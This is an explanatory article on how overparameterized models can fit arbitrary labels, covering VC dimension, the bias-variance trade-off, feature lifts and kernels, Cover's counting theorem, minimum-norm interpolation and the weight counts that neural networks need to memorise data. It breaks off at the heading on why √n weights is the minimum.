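# How overparameterized models fit arbitrary labels, and what that says about generalisation

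## Fitting the training data and predicting new data

Supervised learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer uses examples with known answers to produce a rule for answering new cases. Spam filters and systems that read handwritten digits work this way. The rule comes from a model, a formula with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the formula's answers match the known ones. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match any answers, even ones picked at random. Statistics textbooks have long treated a perfect match as a warning sign, because a formula that can match anything might have captured only accidental patterns in the training examples. Modern neural networks can match any answers too, yet many of them predict new cases very well.

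### Five points on a line

A simple data set pairs the positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a number line with the numbers 2, 1, 4, 3 and 6, in that order. The positions are the *inputs* and the numbers are the *labels*. Each input and its label form an *example*, and the five examples are the *training data*. In practice, an input may be a photograph, stored as a list of pixel values, and its label may be a category such as "cat".

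Suppose that each label equals its position plus some noise, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. This is *label noise*, the part of the labels that nobody could predict from the inputs. New examples follow the same recipe, at positions spread evenly between 1 and 5. Whoever fits the model sees the five examples and not the recipe. (The usual assumption, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe as crucial to the classical theory, is that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Five evenly spaced positions bend that assumption a little, for the sake of clean arithmetic.)

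A *parameter* is an adjustable number in a model. The straight line a + bx has two parameters, a and b. A neural network's parameters are the weights on its connections, and there are often millions or billions of them. A *model class* is the set of all functions that a model can produce as its parameters vary, such as all straight lines, or all polynomials of degree four, which have five parameters.

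The *training error* of a fitted model is its average penalty on the training examples. If the penalty is the squared difference between prediction and label, the best straight line through the five points is "position plus 0.2", with a training error of 0.96. The *test error* is the average penalty on new examples. The line is 0.2 above the true rule everywhere, which contributes 0.04, and the noise in new labels contributes 1 on average, so the test error is 1.04.

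The difference between the two, here 0.08, is the *generalisation gap*. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) introduces it by writing test error as training error plus the gap, which the book calls a tautology. Once the training error is small, only the gap can make the test error large. But the book also notes that a predictor that always answers 0 has a small gap and is almost always useless. This report uses *generalisation* to mean accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, though some authors, including Sterkenburg and colleagues, use "good generalization" to mean a small gap.

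A polynomial of degree four has five parameters, enough to pass through all five points, so its training error is zero. Fitting every training label exactly is called *interpolation*, and any parameter setting that does it is an *interpolator*. Between the points, the curve swings up and down. At position 1.5, where the neighbouring labels are 2 and 1 and the true rule gives 1.5, the polynomial gives −0.125. Its test error is about 2.05, roughly twice that of the straight line. Because its training error is zero, the gap equals the test error.

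With a sixth parameter the model becomes *overparameterized*: it has more adjustable parameters than the training data supply constraints. Five examples fix five numbers, and one is left free. The consequence is easy to write out. Take the degree-four polynomial and add

c (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5),

where c is any number. The added piece is zero at every training position, so the training error stays at zero whatever c is. The test error does not stay put. It is about 2.05 when c is 0, 5.7 when c is 1, and 371 when c is 10. Training error cannot tell these models apart.

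One example supplies one constraint when the model outputs a single number. If the model outputs ten scores, one for each of ten classes, interpolation takes about ten times as many parameters, according to *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019). The parameters must also be independent, so two numbers that enter the formula only through their sum count as one. Even with a large parameter count, training may stop short of interpolation. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021), a survey of the theory, excludes the pretraining of large language models because such training often passes over the text only once or a few times and need not bring the error on it near zero.

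### Expressivity, optimisation and generalisation

The example involves three questions that people often treat as one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* lists them as representation, optimisation and generalisation, and Zhao (2026) organises *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, around much the same division.

*Expressivity*, or capacity, describes what a model class can represent, and so whether some setting of its parameters fits a given set of labels. Degree-four polynomials, for example, can fit any labels at five distinct positions. Expressivity does not depend on where the labels came from or how the model is trained.

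*Optimisation* concerns whether training finds such a setting. For the polynomial, this means solving five linear equations. Neural networks have no such shortcut, and the standard method is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a few training examples at random and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error on them. A class may well contain a perfect fit that this procedure never reaches. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the procedure may be able to reach only some of the functions in the class, in which case the effective capacity is smaller than the nominal capacity.

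Generalisation is how well the fitted function predicts new examples, and it can't be determined without some assumption about where the data come from. For example, suppose the labels of the same five points contained no noise and the zigzag curve was the true rule. The class of degree-four polynomials, the training and the fitted function would all be the same, and the training error would still be zero, but the test error would be zero instead of 2.05.

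A yes to one question does not settle the others, but the answers can affect each other. Once the model has the sixth parameter, the value of c depends on the training procedure. A procedure that returns c = 0 and one that returns c = 10 both succeed completely at optimisation, but one predicts about 180 times worse than the other.

### Shattering and VC dimension

The number of parameters is the obvious measure of a model class's expressivity. A more careful measure, for models that give yes-or-no labels, is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it. A model class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class produces exactly those labels. A set of m inputs has 2 to the power m possible labellings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if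 the class shatters sets of every size.

The usual example in the plane is a model that draws a straight line and labels points on one side "yes" and points on the other "no". Suppose three points form the corners of a triangle. If all three labels agree, a line that leaves all the points on one side fits them. Otherwise, one point has a different label from the other two, and a line can separate it from them. Lines can therefore fit all eight labellings, so the class shatters these three points.

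Three points in a row would have failed, because no line separates the middle one from both its neighbours. But the definition requires only that *some* set of three points works, and Zhao stresses the word "some". One good arrangement is therefore enough to show that the VC dimension is at least three, while showing that it is less than four means ruling out every arrangement of four points.

For lines in the plane this takes two cases.

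- One of the four points lies inside the triangle that the other three form, or on its edge. Label it "yes" and the other three "no". A line that has all three corners on its "no" side has the whole triangle on that side, including the point that should be "yes".
- The four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Label the two ends of one diagonal "yes" and the two ends of the other "no". Each diagonal lies entirely on the same side as its ends, so the crossing point would have to be on both sides of the line at once.

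Four points on a single line fail for the same reason as three. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three, and for flat boundaries in d-dimensional space it is d + 1.

The same reasoning works for the polynomials above, if the answer is "yes" wherever the polynomial is positive. Polynomials of degree four shatter the five positions, since they can pass through any pattern of +1 and −1 there. They cannot shatter six, because labels that alternate along six points require five changes of sign, and a polynomial of degree four crosses zero at most four times. The VC dimension is therefore five, which happens to be the number of parameters.

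A model's VC dimension does not always match its number of parameters. The rule that outputs "yes" wherever sin(ax) is positive has a single parameter, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because on suitably chosen points a large enough value of a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any pattern of labels. Zhao uses the example to warn against confusing VC dimension with parameter count. Sterkenburg and colleagues also conclude from it that a list of parameters is only one way of describing a family of functions, and that its length need not reflect how flexibly the family fits data. For neural networks, the number of weights is still a rough guide to capacity, and much of the experimental work uses it as one.

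VC dimension is a property of a whole class of models, so it doesn't depend on which model training returns or on the data that model will be used on. Theorems guarantee a small gap between training error and error on new data when the VC dimension is low. A high value only means this guarantee is missing, and Sterkenburg and colleagues state explicitly that a model can still predict well without it.

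### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Why, then, did anyone expect high capacity to do harm? The standard explanation runs through two quantities called bias and variance. Imagine collecting the five labels again and again, with fresh noise each time, and refitting the model to each new set. The *bias* is the distance between the average of all these fits and the best possible predictor. The *variance* measures how widely the individual fits scatter around their own average. For squared error, as Dar and colleagues set out, the expected test error is an exact sum:

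expected test error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error.

The irreducible error is the label noise, which no predictor can remove.

The sum for the five points is easy to work out if new examples appear only at the five training positions. The noise contributes 1 in every row of the table.

| Polynomial | Parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Expected test error | Expected training error |
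|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Straight line | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Degree two | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Degree three | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Degree four | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A constant has a large bias because it misses the upward slope. The straight line has the right shape, so its bias is zero. Each further parameter only adds 0.2 to the variance (the noise variance divided by the number of examples), because it gives the fit one more way to follow the noise. By degree four, the prediction at each position equals the noisy training label. Its squared error from the true rule averages 1, and the independent noise in a fresh label adds another 1, so the test error is 2.

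Training error falls all the way down the table. Test error falls and then rises, so its graph against model size is U-shaped. Belkin and colleagues describe the classical advice as a search for the "sweet spot" at the bottom of the U. Models to the left of it *underfit* because they are too rigid to capture the pattern, while those to the right *overfit* because they also capture chance details of the training data.

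Textbooks commonly teach this picture. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) lists seven that contain it and quotes Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook on "very flexible models having low bias and high variance". Belkin and colleagues quote the strongest version, which concerns interpolation, from the widely used textbook by Hastie and colleagues: a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly".

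*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that the bias-variance decomposition does not imply a trade-off, though textbooks suggest it does. The decomposition is an identity, so it holds whether variance rises with model size, falls or does neither, and a trade-off in some models does not prove that there is one in all models. Variance rises steadily in the table because of a separate fact about least-squares fits with no more parameters than examples. The table stops at five parameters, where interpolation begins. Beyond that point, more than one fit matches the data exactly, and the predictions between the training positions depend on which fit the training procedure returns. In some experiments on larger models, test error falls a second time, a pattern called double descent.

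Large neural networks often reach zero training error, and can do so even on random labels. Yet many of them predict new examples accurately after training on real labels. Since a network that can fit arbitrary labels may predict well or badly, something other than this capacity must determine how well it predicts after training.

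## How adding features lets a linear model fit any labels

Linear models are the easiest place to see how a model can fit any labels, because fitting one means solving a set of linear equations. A linear model is linear in its weights, so its graph can be a curve. For example, a degree-four polynomial in the position x multiplies each of the five numbers 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ by a weight and adds up the results. These numbers are *features*, and a map from an input to a longer list of features is a *feature lift*.

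Suppose there are n examples and p features. Write the features of each example as a row, and stack the rows into a table Φ with n rows and p columns. If w is the list of p weights and y is the list of n labels, a perfect fit means

Φw = y.

### When every set of labels has a fit

The product Φw is a weighted sum of the columns of Φ, so the model can fit the labels y perfectly exactly when y is such a sum. The *rank* of Φ is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The weighted sums of the columns form a space whose dimension is the rank, and all possible lists of n labels form a space of dimension n. Therefore Φw = y has a solution for every y exactly when Φ has rank n. The rank cannot exceed the number of columns, p, so p must be at least n.

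But p ≥ n does not guarantee that a linear model can fit any labels. For example, with three examples at x = 1, 2 and 3 and the three features 1, x and 2x, every weighted sum of the features is a straight line, and no straight line passes through the labels 0, 1, 0. Adding another hundred multiples of x would raise the parameter count to 103 but leave the rank at two.

No lift can fit different labels on identical inputs. If the training data contain the same photograph twice, once labelled "cat" and once labelled "dog", the two rows of Φ are identical under every lift, so any weights give both copies the same prediction. A lift can also create this problem by mapping two different inputs to the same features. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies image networks whose output stays the same when the image shifts sideways or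 up and down. Such a network cannot give different labels to an image and its shifted copy, however many weights it has.

Without duplicates of either kind, the rank is usually n once p reaches n. For example, if the rows are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction, the rank is n with probability one, as Dar and colleagues note.

### XOR

The standard small example is "exclusive or" (XOR), the rule that gives yes when exactly one of two conditions holds. Here 1 means yes and −1 means no. The table lists the four possible inputs with four features of each.

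| Input (x₁, x₂) | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | XOR label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A linear model with only the features 1, x₁ and x₂ has three weights, a, b and c. The predictions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are a + b + c and a − b − c, which add up to 2a. The predictions at the other two corners also add up to 2a. But the XOR labels add up to −2 on one diagonal and 2 on the other, so no weights fit them. No weights can get all the signs right either, because a would have to be both negative and positive.

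With these three features, a linear model can fit 6 of the 16 possible labellings exactly. If only the signs have to match, it can fit 14, all except XOR and its opposite. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) describes XOR as only the simplest such failure, because the share of yes-or-no rules that a linear model can represent shrinks quickly as variables are added. The share is 104 of 256 for three variables and 1,882 of 65,536 for four.

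Now add the product x₁x₂ as a fourth feature. Φ becomes a four-by-four matrix. Multiply any two different columns entry by entry, and the results add up to zero. Do the same with a column and itself, and they add up to 4. In matrix terms, ΦᵀΦ is 4 times the identity matrix, where Φᵀ is Φ with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying both sides of Φw = y by Φᵀ then gives

w = Φᵀy/4.

Because Φ is square, ΦΦᵀ is also 4 times the identity, so these weights solve the equation for any y, and all 16 labellings have an exact fit. For XOR, the formula gives the weights 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the model is −x₁x₂. For "and", which is 1 only at (1, 1), it gives −½, ½, ½ and ½.

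The same trick works for any number m of ±1 inputs if the lift contains the product of every subset of them. There are then 2 to the power m features and the same number of possible combinations of input values, and the columns are again at right angles to one another. Twenty inputs would need more than a million features. This lift is effectively a lookup table with one adjustable entry per combination, so it can store any labels.

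### Polynomial, random and kernel lifts

Other lifts need only as many features as there are training examples. If each input is a single number x, a linear model with features 1, x, x², up to xⁿ⁻¹ can fit any labels at n distinct inputs. To see why, suppose some weights give zero at all n inputs. They define a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with n zeros. Only the zero polynomial has that many, so the weights are all zero. The columns of Φ are therefore linearly independent, and Φ has rank n.

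With two or more input variables, a polynomial model may be unable to fit arbitrary labels even when it has as many features as there are points. The six features 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² can't fit arbitrary labels at six points on the unit circle, because x₁² + x₂² − 1 is zero at all six. *Interpolation with the polynomial kernels* (2022) mentions, as a limitation of classical polynomial interpolation, that the points must meet precise geometrical conditions.

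Random features avoid such coincidences. One kind is cos(v·x + b), where v is a random list of numbers, b is a random number and v·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The random draw happens once, and training adjusts only the weights on the resulting features. Suppose the inputs are distinct and the features drawn so far have rank below n. Then some list u of n numbers, not all zero, is at right angles to every existing column. A new feature can fail to raise the rank only if

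u₁cos(v·x₁ + b) + … + uₙcos(v·xₙ + b) = 0,

where x₁ to xₙ are now the training inputs. Waves that belong to distinct inputs are linearly independent functions of v and b, so this sum is not zero everywhere. It is also a very smooth function, of the kind called analytic, and the zeros of such a function have probability zero if, say, v is Gaussian and b is uniform. Each draw therefore raises the rank by one until it reaches n. *Remarks on kernel Bayes' rule* (2015) uses the same fact about zeros for a related result on random inputs.

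*Kernels* make it possible to use infinitely many features without writing any of them down. A kernel K(x, z) is a function of two inputs that equals the dot product of their feature lists. Look for weights that are a weighted sum of the training rows, w = Φᵀα, with one coefficient in α per example. The equation Φw = y becomes

Kα = y,

where K now stands for the n-by-n matrix ΦΦᵀ of kernel values between training inputs. The prediction at a new input x is α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ), so the features themselves never appear.

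The Gaussian kernel on a line, exp(−(x − z)²/2), corresponds to the features

exp(−x²/2) · xᵏ/√(k!), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end.

This lift always permits a perfect fit at distinct positions. Its first n features are again the powers up to xⁿ⁻¹, except that each column and each row is multiplied by a non-zero factor, which does not change the rank. The n rows of Φ are therefore linearly independent. If Kα = 0, then αᵀΦΦᵀα, the squared length of Φᵀα, is also zero. Φᵀα is a weighted sum of the independent rows, so it is zero only when every coefficient in α is zero. K is therefore invertible, and Kα = y has a solution for any labels. The result also holds with any number of input variables. Kernels with this property are called *strictly positive definite*, which *Kernel Methods for Surrogate Modeling* (2019) defines as αᵀKα being positive for every non-zero α and every set of distinct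 inputs.

Having infinitely many features does not guarantee that a linear model can fit every set of labels. *Variational Splines and Generalized Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives a counterexample, the kernel xz·exp(−(x − z)²). It has infinitely many features, but all of them are zero at x = 0, so a model built on it predicts 0 there, whatever the label.

### Cover's count of achievable labellings

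A classifier that answers yes or no needs only the sign of each prediction to match the label, which is an easier task than matching a number. Thomas Cover worked out how much easier. His formula applies to n inputs in *general position*, which means that any p of their feature vectors (or all of them, if there are fewer than p) are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a linear model with p features can achieve is then

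C(n, p) = 2 × [the sum of the binomial coefficients (n−1 choose k) for k from 0 to p − 1].

The proof, which Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, both set out, adds one input at a time. Take a labelling of the first n inputs that some weights achieve. If some of the weights that achieve it give exactly zero at the new input, a tiny adjustment tips the new prediction either way, and the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring a zero at the new input removes one degree of freedom from the weights, so C(n, p − 1) of the old labellings extend twice. This gives the rule

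C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1),

and the formula follows by repetition from a single input, which has two labellings.

For four points and two features, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. We can check this by rotating the boundary, which is a line through the origin in the plane of features x₁ and x₂. In a full turn, the line passes over each of the four points twice, and the labels change each time, so eight different labellings appear.

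That is half of all labellings, as it is whenever n = 2p, because the sum then contains the first p of 2p binomial coefficients and the other p have the same values in reverse order. When n is at most p, the sum contains every coefficient, so a linear model can fit every labelling.

The next table applies the formula to polynomials of degree four, which have five features. The last column gives the share of achievable labellings that don't determine the answer at a position not in the training data, because some polynomials that get every training sign right give yes there and others give no.

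| Examples | Achievable labellings | Share of all labellings | Share of achievable labellings that leave a new position open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 94% |
| 6 | 62 | 97% | 84% |
| 8 | 198 | 77% | 65% |
| 10 | 512 | 50% | 51% |
| 15 | 2,942 | 9% | 32% |
| 20 | 10,072 | 1% | 23% |

The drop around n = 2p becomes sharper as p grows. With 1,000 features, the model can fit all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 inputs, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 inputs. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) therefore gives the capacity of such a model as 2p patterns. The VC dimension is only p, because it requires the model to be able to fit every labelling, not just a typical one.

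Inputs outside general position have fewer achievable labellings. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that the count is then at most C(n, r), with the rank r of the feature vectors in place of p. Data such as images tend to occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the number of features can overstate how many labellings of such data a model can achieve.

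The last column of the table comes from the same argument as the proof. A new input is open exactly when some suitable weights give zero there, so the share is C(n, p − 1)/C(n, p). Cover points out that this share stays high even when a random labelling is almost certainly not achievable. But the calculation treats all labellings as equally likely, which according to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* does not hold in practice at all. Cover's report also leaves out how real categories cluster and the effect of the training algorithm. The count is good evidence about what a model can fit, but much weaker evidence about how it will predict on real data.

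### Why a perfect fit does not fix the prediction

When p is larger than n, exact fits constrain new predictions even less. The *null space* of Φ is the set of all lists of weights v with Φv = 0. If w₀ is an interpolator, so that Φw₀ = y, then adding any such v gives another interpolator, because v changes no training prediction. Any two interpolators also differ by a member of the null space. The interpolators are therefore w₀ plus the whole null space, which has p − n dimensions if the rank is n. For the five points in the previous section, the null space of the degree-five lift consists of the coefficients of c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) for every number c.

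Consider a new input with feature vector φ, and suppose that φ is not a weighted sum of the training rows. Then for any number t, some interpolator predicts exactly t at the new input. To prove it, split φ into two parts, r + v, where r is a weighted sum of the training rows and v is at right angles to all of them. The second part is not zero, since otherwise φ would be a weighted sum of the rows. Being at right angles to every row means that Φv = 0, so w₀ + sv fits the training data for any number s. Its prediction at the new input is

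φ·(w₀ + sv) = φ·w₀ + s|v|²,

where |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v. Setting s = (t − φ·w₀)/|v|² makes this equal to t.

Two points and three features are enough to see it happen. Let the features be 1, x and x², and let the training data be the label 0 at position 0 and the label 1 at position 1. The first label forces the constant weight to be 0, and the second forces the other two weights to add up to 1. Every interpolator therefore has the form

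(1 − c)x + cx².

At position 2 it predicts 2 + 2c, which is 2 when c = 0, 10 when c = 4, and −10 when c = −6.

If φ *is* a weighted sum of the training rows, every interpolator predicts the sum of the training labels with the same weights. In the example this happens only at positions 0 and 1. With a Gaussian kernel it happens only at the training inputs, because the kernel could fit any other input as one more example with any label. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) mentions this as a way to construct bad interpolators on purpose, by fitting the correct labels on the training data and random labels on the test data.

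*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) defines an "ideal interpolator" as the solution of Φw = y with the lowest test error. Finding it requires knowing the true rule, so it serves only as a benchmark. A practical method has to choose an interpolator by a criterion computable from the training data.

### The minimum-norm interpolator and gradient descent

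The most common criterion is to choose the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Any list of weights splits into a weighted sum of the training rows, Φᵀα, and a part v in the null space. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras

|w|² = |Φᵀα|² + |v|².

The null-space part adds to the norm and does nothing for the fit, so the smallest solution has v = 0. What remains is ΦΦᵀα = y. When Φ has rank n, the matrix ΦΦᵀ has an inverse, by the same argument as for the Gaussian kernel, and therefore

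w = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y.

Solving Kα = y gives this same solution, so the kernel method produces the minimum-norm interpolator. In the example with two points, the minimum-norm weights are 0, ½ and ½, and the prediction at position 2 is 3.

Gradient descent reaches the same solution without any instruction to keep the weights small. For squared error, each step changes the weights by

w ← w + ηΦᵀ(y − Φw),

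where η is the step size. The change is always a weighted sum of the training rows. If the weights start at zero, they remain such a sum throughout, and the null-space part never leaves zero. Meanwhile, each step multiplies the remaining errors y − Φw by I − ηΦΦᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. With rank n and a step size no larger than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ, the condition given by Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, the errors shrink to zero. The only interpolator that is a weighted sum of the training rows is the minimum-norm one, so that is where the procedure ends. Stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of one training row at a time, so if it reaches a perfect fit from zero, it also ends there.

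In the example, both training rows have equal second and third entries, so when gradient descent starts from zero, the weights on x and x² stay equal at every step and end at ½ each. If the weights instead start at 0, −5 and 5, they lie in the null space, and gradient descent never removes that part. They end at 0, −4.5 and 5.5, which fits both labels and predicts 13 at position 2.

This is a simple case of *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some interpolators rather than others even though the training objective doesn't explicitly favour them. The proof requires Φ to stay fixed during training. Hastie and colleagues caution that the link from linear models to neural networks holds only when the network's weights barely change during training, whereas networks in general learn their features as they train.

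A small norm may be some reason to trust an interpolator, because preferring small norms penalises some implausible fits. For example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and two inputs 0.1 apart, fitting the label 1 at both inputs requires a squared norm of about 1, while fitting 1 and −1 requires about 401. Both fits are possible, but labels that change sharply between nearby inputs require a much larger norm.

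However, the norm depends on the choice of features, not just on the functions they can represent. For the five points of the previous section and polynomials of degree five, the minimum-norm interpolator has c ≈ 0.18 and a test error of about 2.17. Replacing x by x − 3 in every feature leaves the class of polynomials unchanged, but the minimum-norm interpolator then has c ≈ −0.10 and a test error of about 2.08. Both have a higher test error than the degree-four fit, which has c = 0 and an error of 2.05.

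Extra features can also lower the norm while making a prediction more extreme. Adding a feature never raises the minimum norm, because the old weights still fit the data if the new feature gets a weight of zero. With the two points at x = 0 and x = 1, labelled 0 and 1, and the features 1, x, x², up to xᵐ, the minimum-norm solution gives each power of x a weight of 1/m, so its squared norm is 1/m. At x = 2, it predicts 2 when m is 1 and about 205 when m is 10.

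How well minimum-norm interpolators predict on real data depends on the lift. Zhang and colleagues solved Kα = y for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The kernel matrix took up 30 gigabytes, the calculation took under three minutes, and the interpolator misclassified 1.2% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels had a test error of 46%, and a lift through 32,000 random image filters reduced it to 17%. Comparing norms across lifts does not reliably predict which lift will have the lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues applied a wavelet transform to the MNIST digits first, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error halved to 0.6%.

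## How many weights a neural network needs to memorise its data

A linear model needs at least n features to fit any labels on n examples. A neural network also adjusts the features, which changes the number of weights it needs. A *neuron* multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold and applies a fixed function. The most common choice is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer of neurons takes the previous layer's outputs as inputs. *Width* is the number of neurons in the largest layer, and *depth* is the number of layers. A network *memorises* n points if, for every possible labelling, some setting of its weights (thresholds included) fits all the labels.

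### A construction with 2n + d weights

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points with d coordinates each. The network computes

f(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0).

The direction a contributes d weights, and the thresholds b and output weights w contribute n each.

The proof first projects the points onto a line, using a vector a for which the numbers a·x differ for all n points. A vector fails only if it is perpendicular to the difference between two of the points, so each pair rules out one hyperplane of choices. Finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space, so a random direction works with probability one. The proof then labels the projected positions z₁ to zₙ in increasing order and places the thresholds so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ < … < bₙ < zₙ.

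At z₁ only the first neuron has a non-zero output, at z₂ only the first two do, and so on. The first equation therefore contains only w₁, the second only w₁ and w₂, and each later equation adds one unknown. The new unknown wᵢ is multiplied by zᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so we can solve the equations in order for any labels. In the terms of the previous section, the hidden layer is a feature lift that makes Φ triangular.

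Take the positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels 1, −1 and 1. The equations are

0.5w₁ = 1,
1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = −1,
2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1,

and the solution is 2, −8 and 16. The weights grow because each neuron has to undo the slope that the earlier ones left behind. The function rises to 2 at position 1.5, falls through −1 at position 2, and reaches −4 before the third neuron turns it around. If the labels keep alternating at positions 4 and 5, the next weights are −24 and 32.

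How fast the weights grow depends on where the thresholds are. With thresholds at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, −3, 4, −4 and 4, and they stay at that size however many points follow. Thresholds at the previous point still give triangular equations. With thresholds at 0.75, 1.75, 2.75 and 3.75, the weights are 4, −24, 88 and −280, and they roughly triple in size at each step. Zhang and colleagues suggest bounding the weights through the smallest eigenvalue of the triangular matrix, which is the smallest zᵢ − bᵢ. But in the earlier example that eigenvalue is 0.5 for any number of points while the weights grow without limit, so the eigenvalue alone can't bound them.

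Projecting the data onto a line also creates a difficulty, because the function that fits the labels may have to be steep. Suppose n points in a ball of radius 1 have random labels of 1 and −1. Projecting them onto a unit vector places them in an interval of length 2, where about half of the neighbouring pairs have opposite labels. At least one of these opposite-label pairs is at most about 4/n apart, so the function must have a slope of at least about n/2 there.

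The network needs only 2n + d weights because all n neurons share the direction a. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 points with 3,072 coordinates each, so memorising it takes 103,072 weights. An ordinary two-layer network of n neurons, each with its own direction, would have about 154 million. Zhang and colleagues also show that the network can be made deeper and narrower by cutting the line into k intervals and having each layer handle the points in one of them. The width falls to about n/k, and the number of weights stays proportional to n + d.

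### From threshold units to √n weights

Researchers studied this question long before ReLU networks, using networks of *threshold units*, neurons that output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Before 1988, they knew that n − 1 of these units in one layer could fit any yes-or-no labels on n points. Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) reduced this to n/d, rounded up, for points in d dimensions that are in general position, meaning here that no hyperplane contains more than d of them.

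*Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the proof. A hyperplane through d points with the less common label misses all the other points, so a thin enough slab around it does too. Two threshold units, one for each face of the slab, produce a function that is 1 inside the slab and 0 outside. At most n/2 points have the less common label, so about n/(2d) slabs cover them, using about n/d units. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, Baum's theorem gives 17 units, but each unit has over 3,000 weights, so the total is about 52,000 weights, still roughly one per example.

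Bubeck and colleagues extended this to arbitrary real labels with four times as many ReLU neurons. Each group of four neurons computes a function that is zero outside a slab and equals v·x at the d data points inside it. Solving d linear equations for v fits the labels of those points. This construction needs large weights. For random points on a sphere, the sum of the neurons' weight sizes is at least of order n²/√d, while the minimum for any network that fits random labels is about √n. The same paper constructs a network that comes close to the minimum in both number of neurons and total weight size, if a small error is acceptable.

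Baum also suggested that a network with two hidden layers might need only about √n units, since two layers of √n units have n connections between them. *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) credits Huang with proving this in 2003 for smooth "sigmoid" neurons. The number of weights in these networks was still proportional to n.

Park and colleagues were the first to show that a network can memorise n examples with fewer than n weights, using about n^(2/3). In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) reduced this number to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors and the d weights applied to the input. Their theorem assumes that the points are at least a minimum distance apart and that the set of possible labels is finite.

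Their network stores many examples in the digits of a single weight. Suppose that four projected positions, 2, 5, 9 and 12, have the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. In binary the positions are 0010, 0101, 1001 and 1100, and joining them end to end gives the number 9,628. Joining the labels gives 1011, which is 11 in decimal. To label position 9, the network reads the binary form of 9,628 four digits at a time, finds a match in the third group, and outputs the third digit of 1011, which is 1.

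For n points, the network divides the line into blocks of B points and stores two such numbers per block, which takes about n/B weights. One part of the network identifies the block that contains the input and passes on its two numbers. Another part reads them in about B steps, with a few neurons per step. Since all the blocks share these layers, the network needs about n/B + B weights in total, which is smallest when B is √n. The network is only 12 neurons wide but about √n layers deep.

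### Why √n is the minimum

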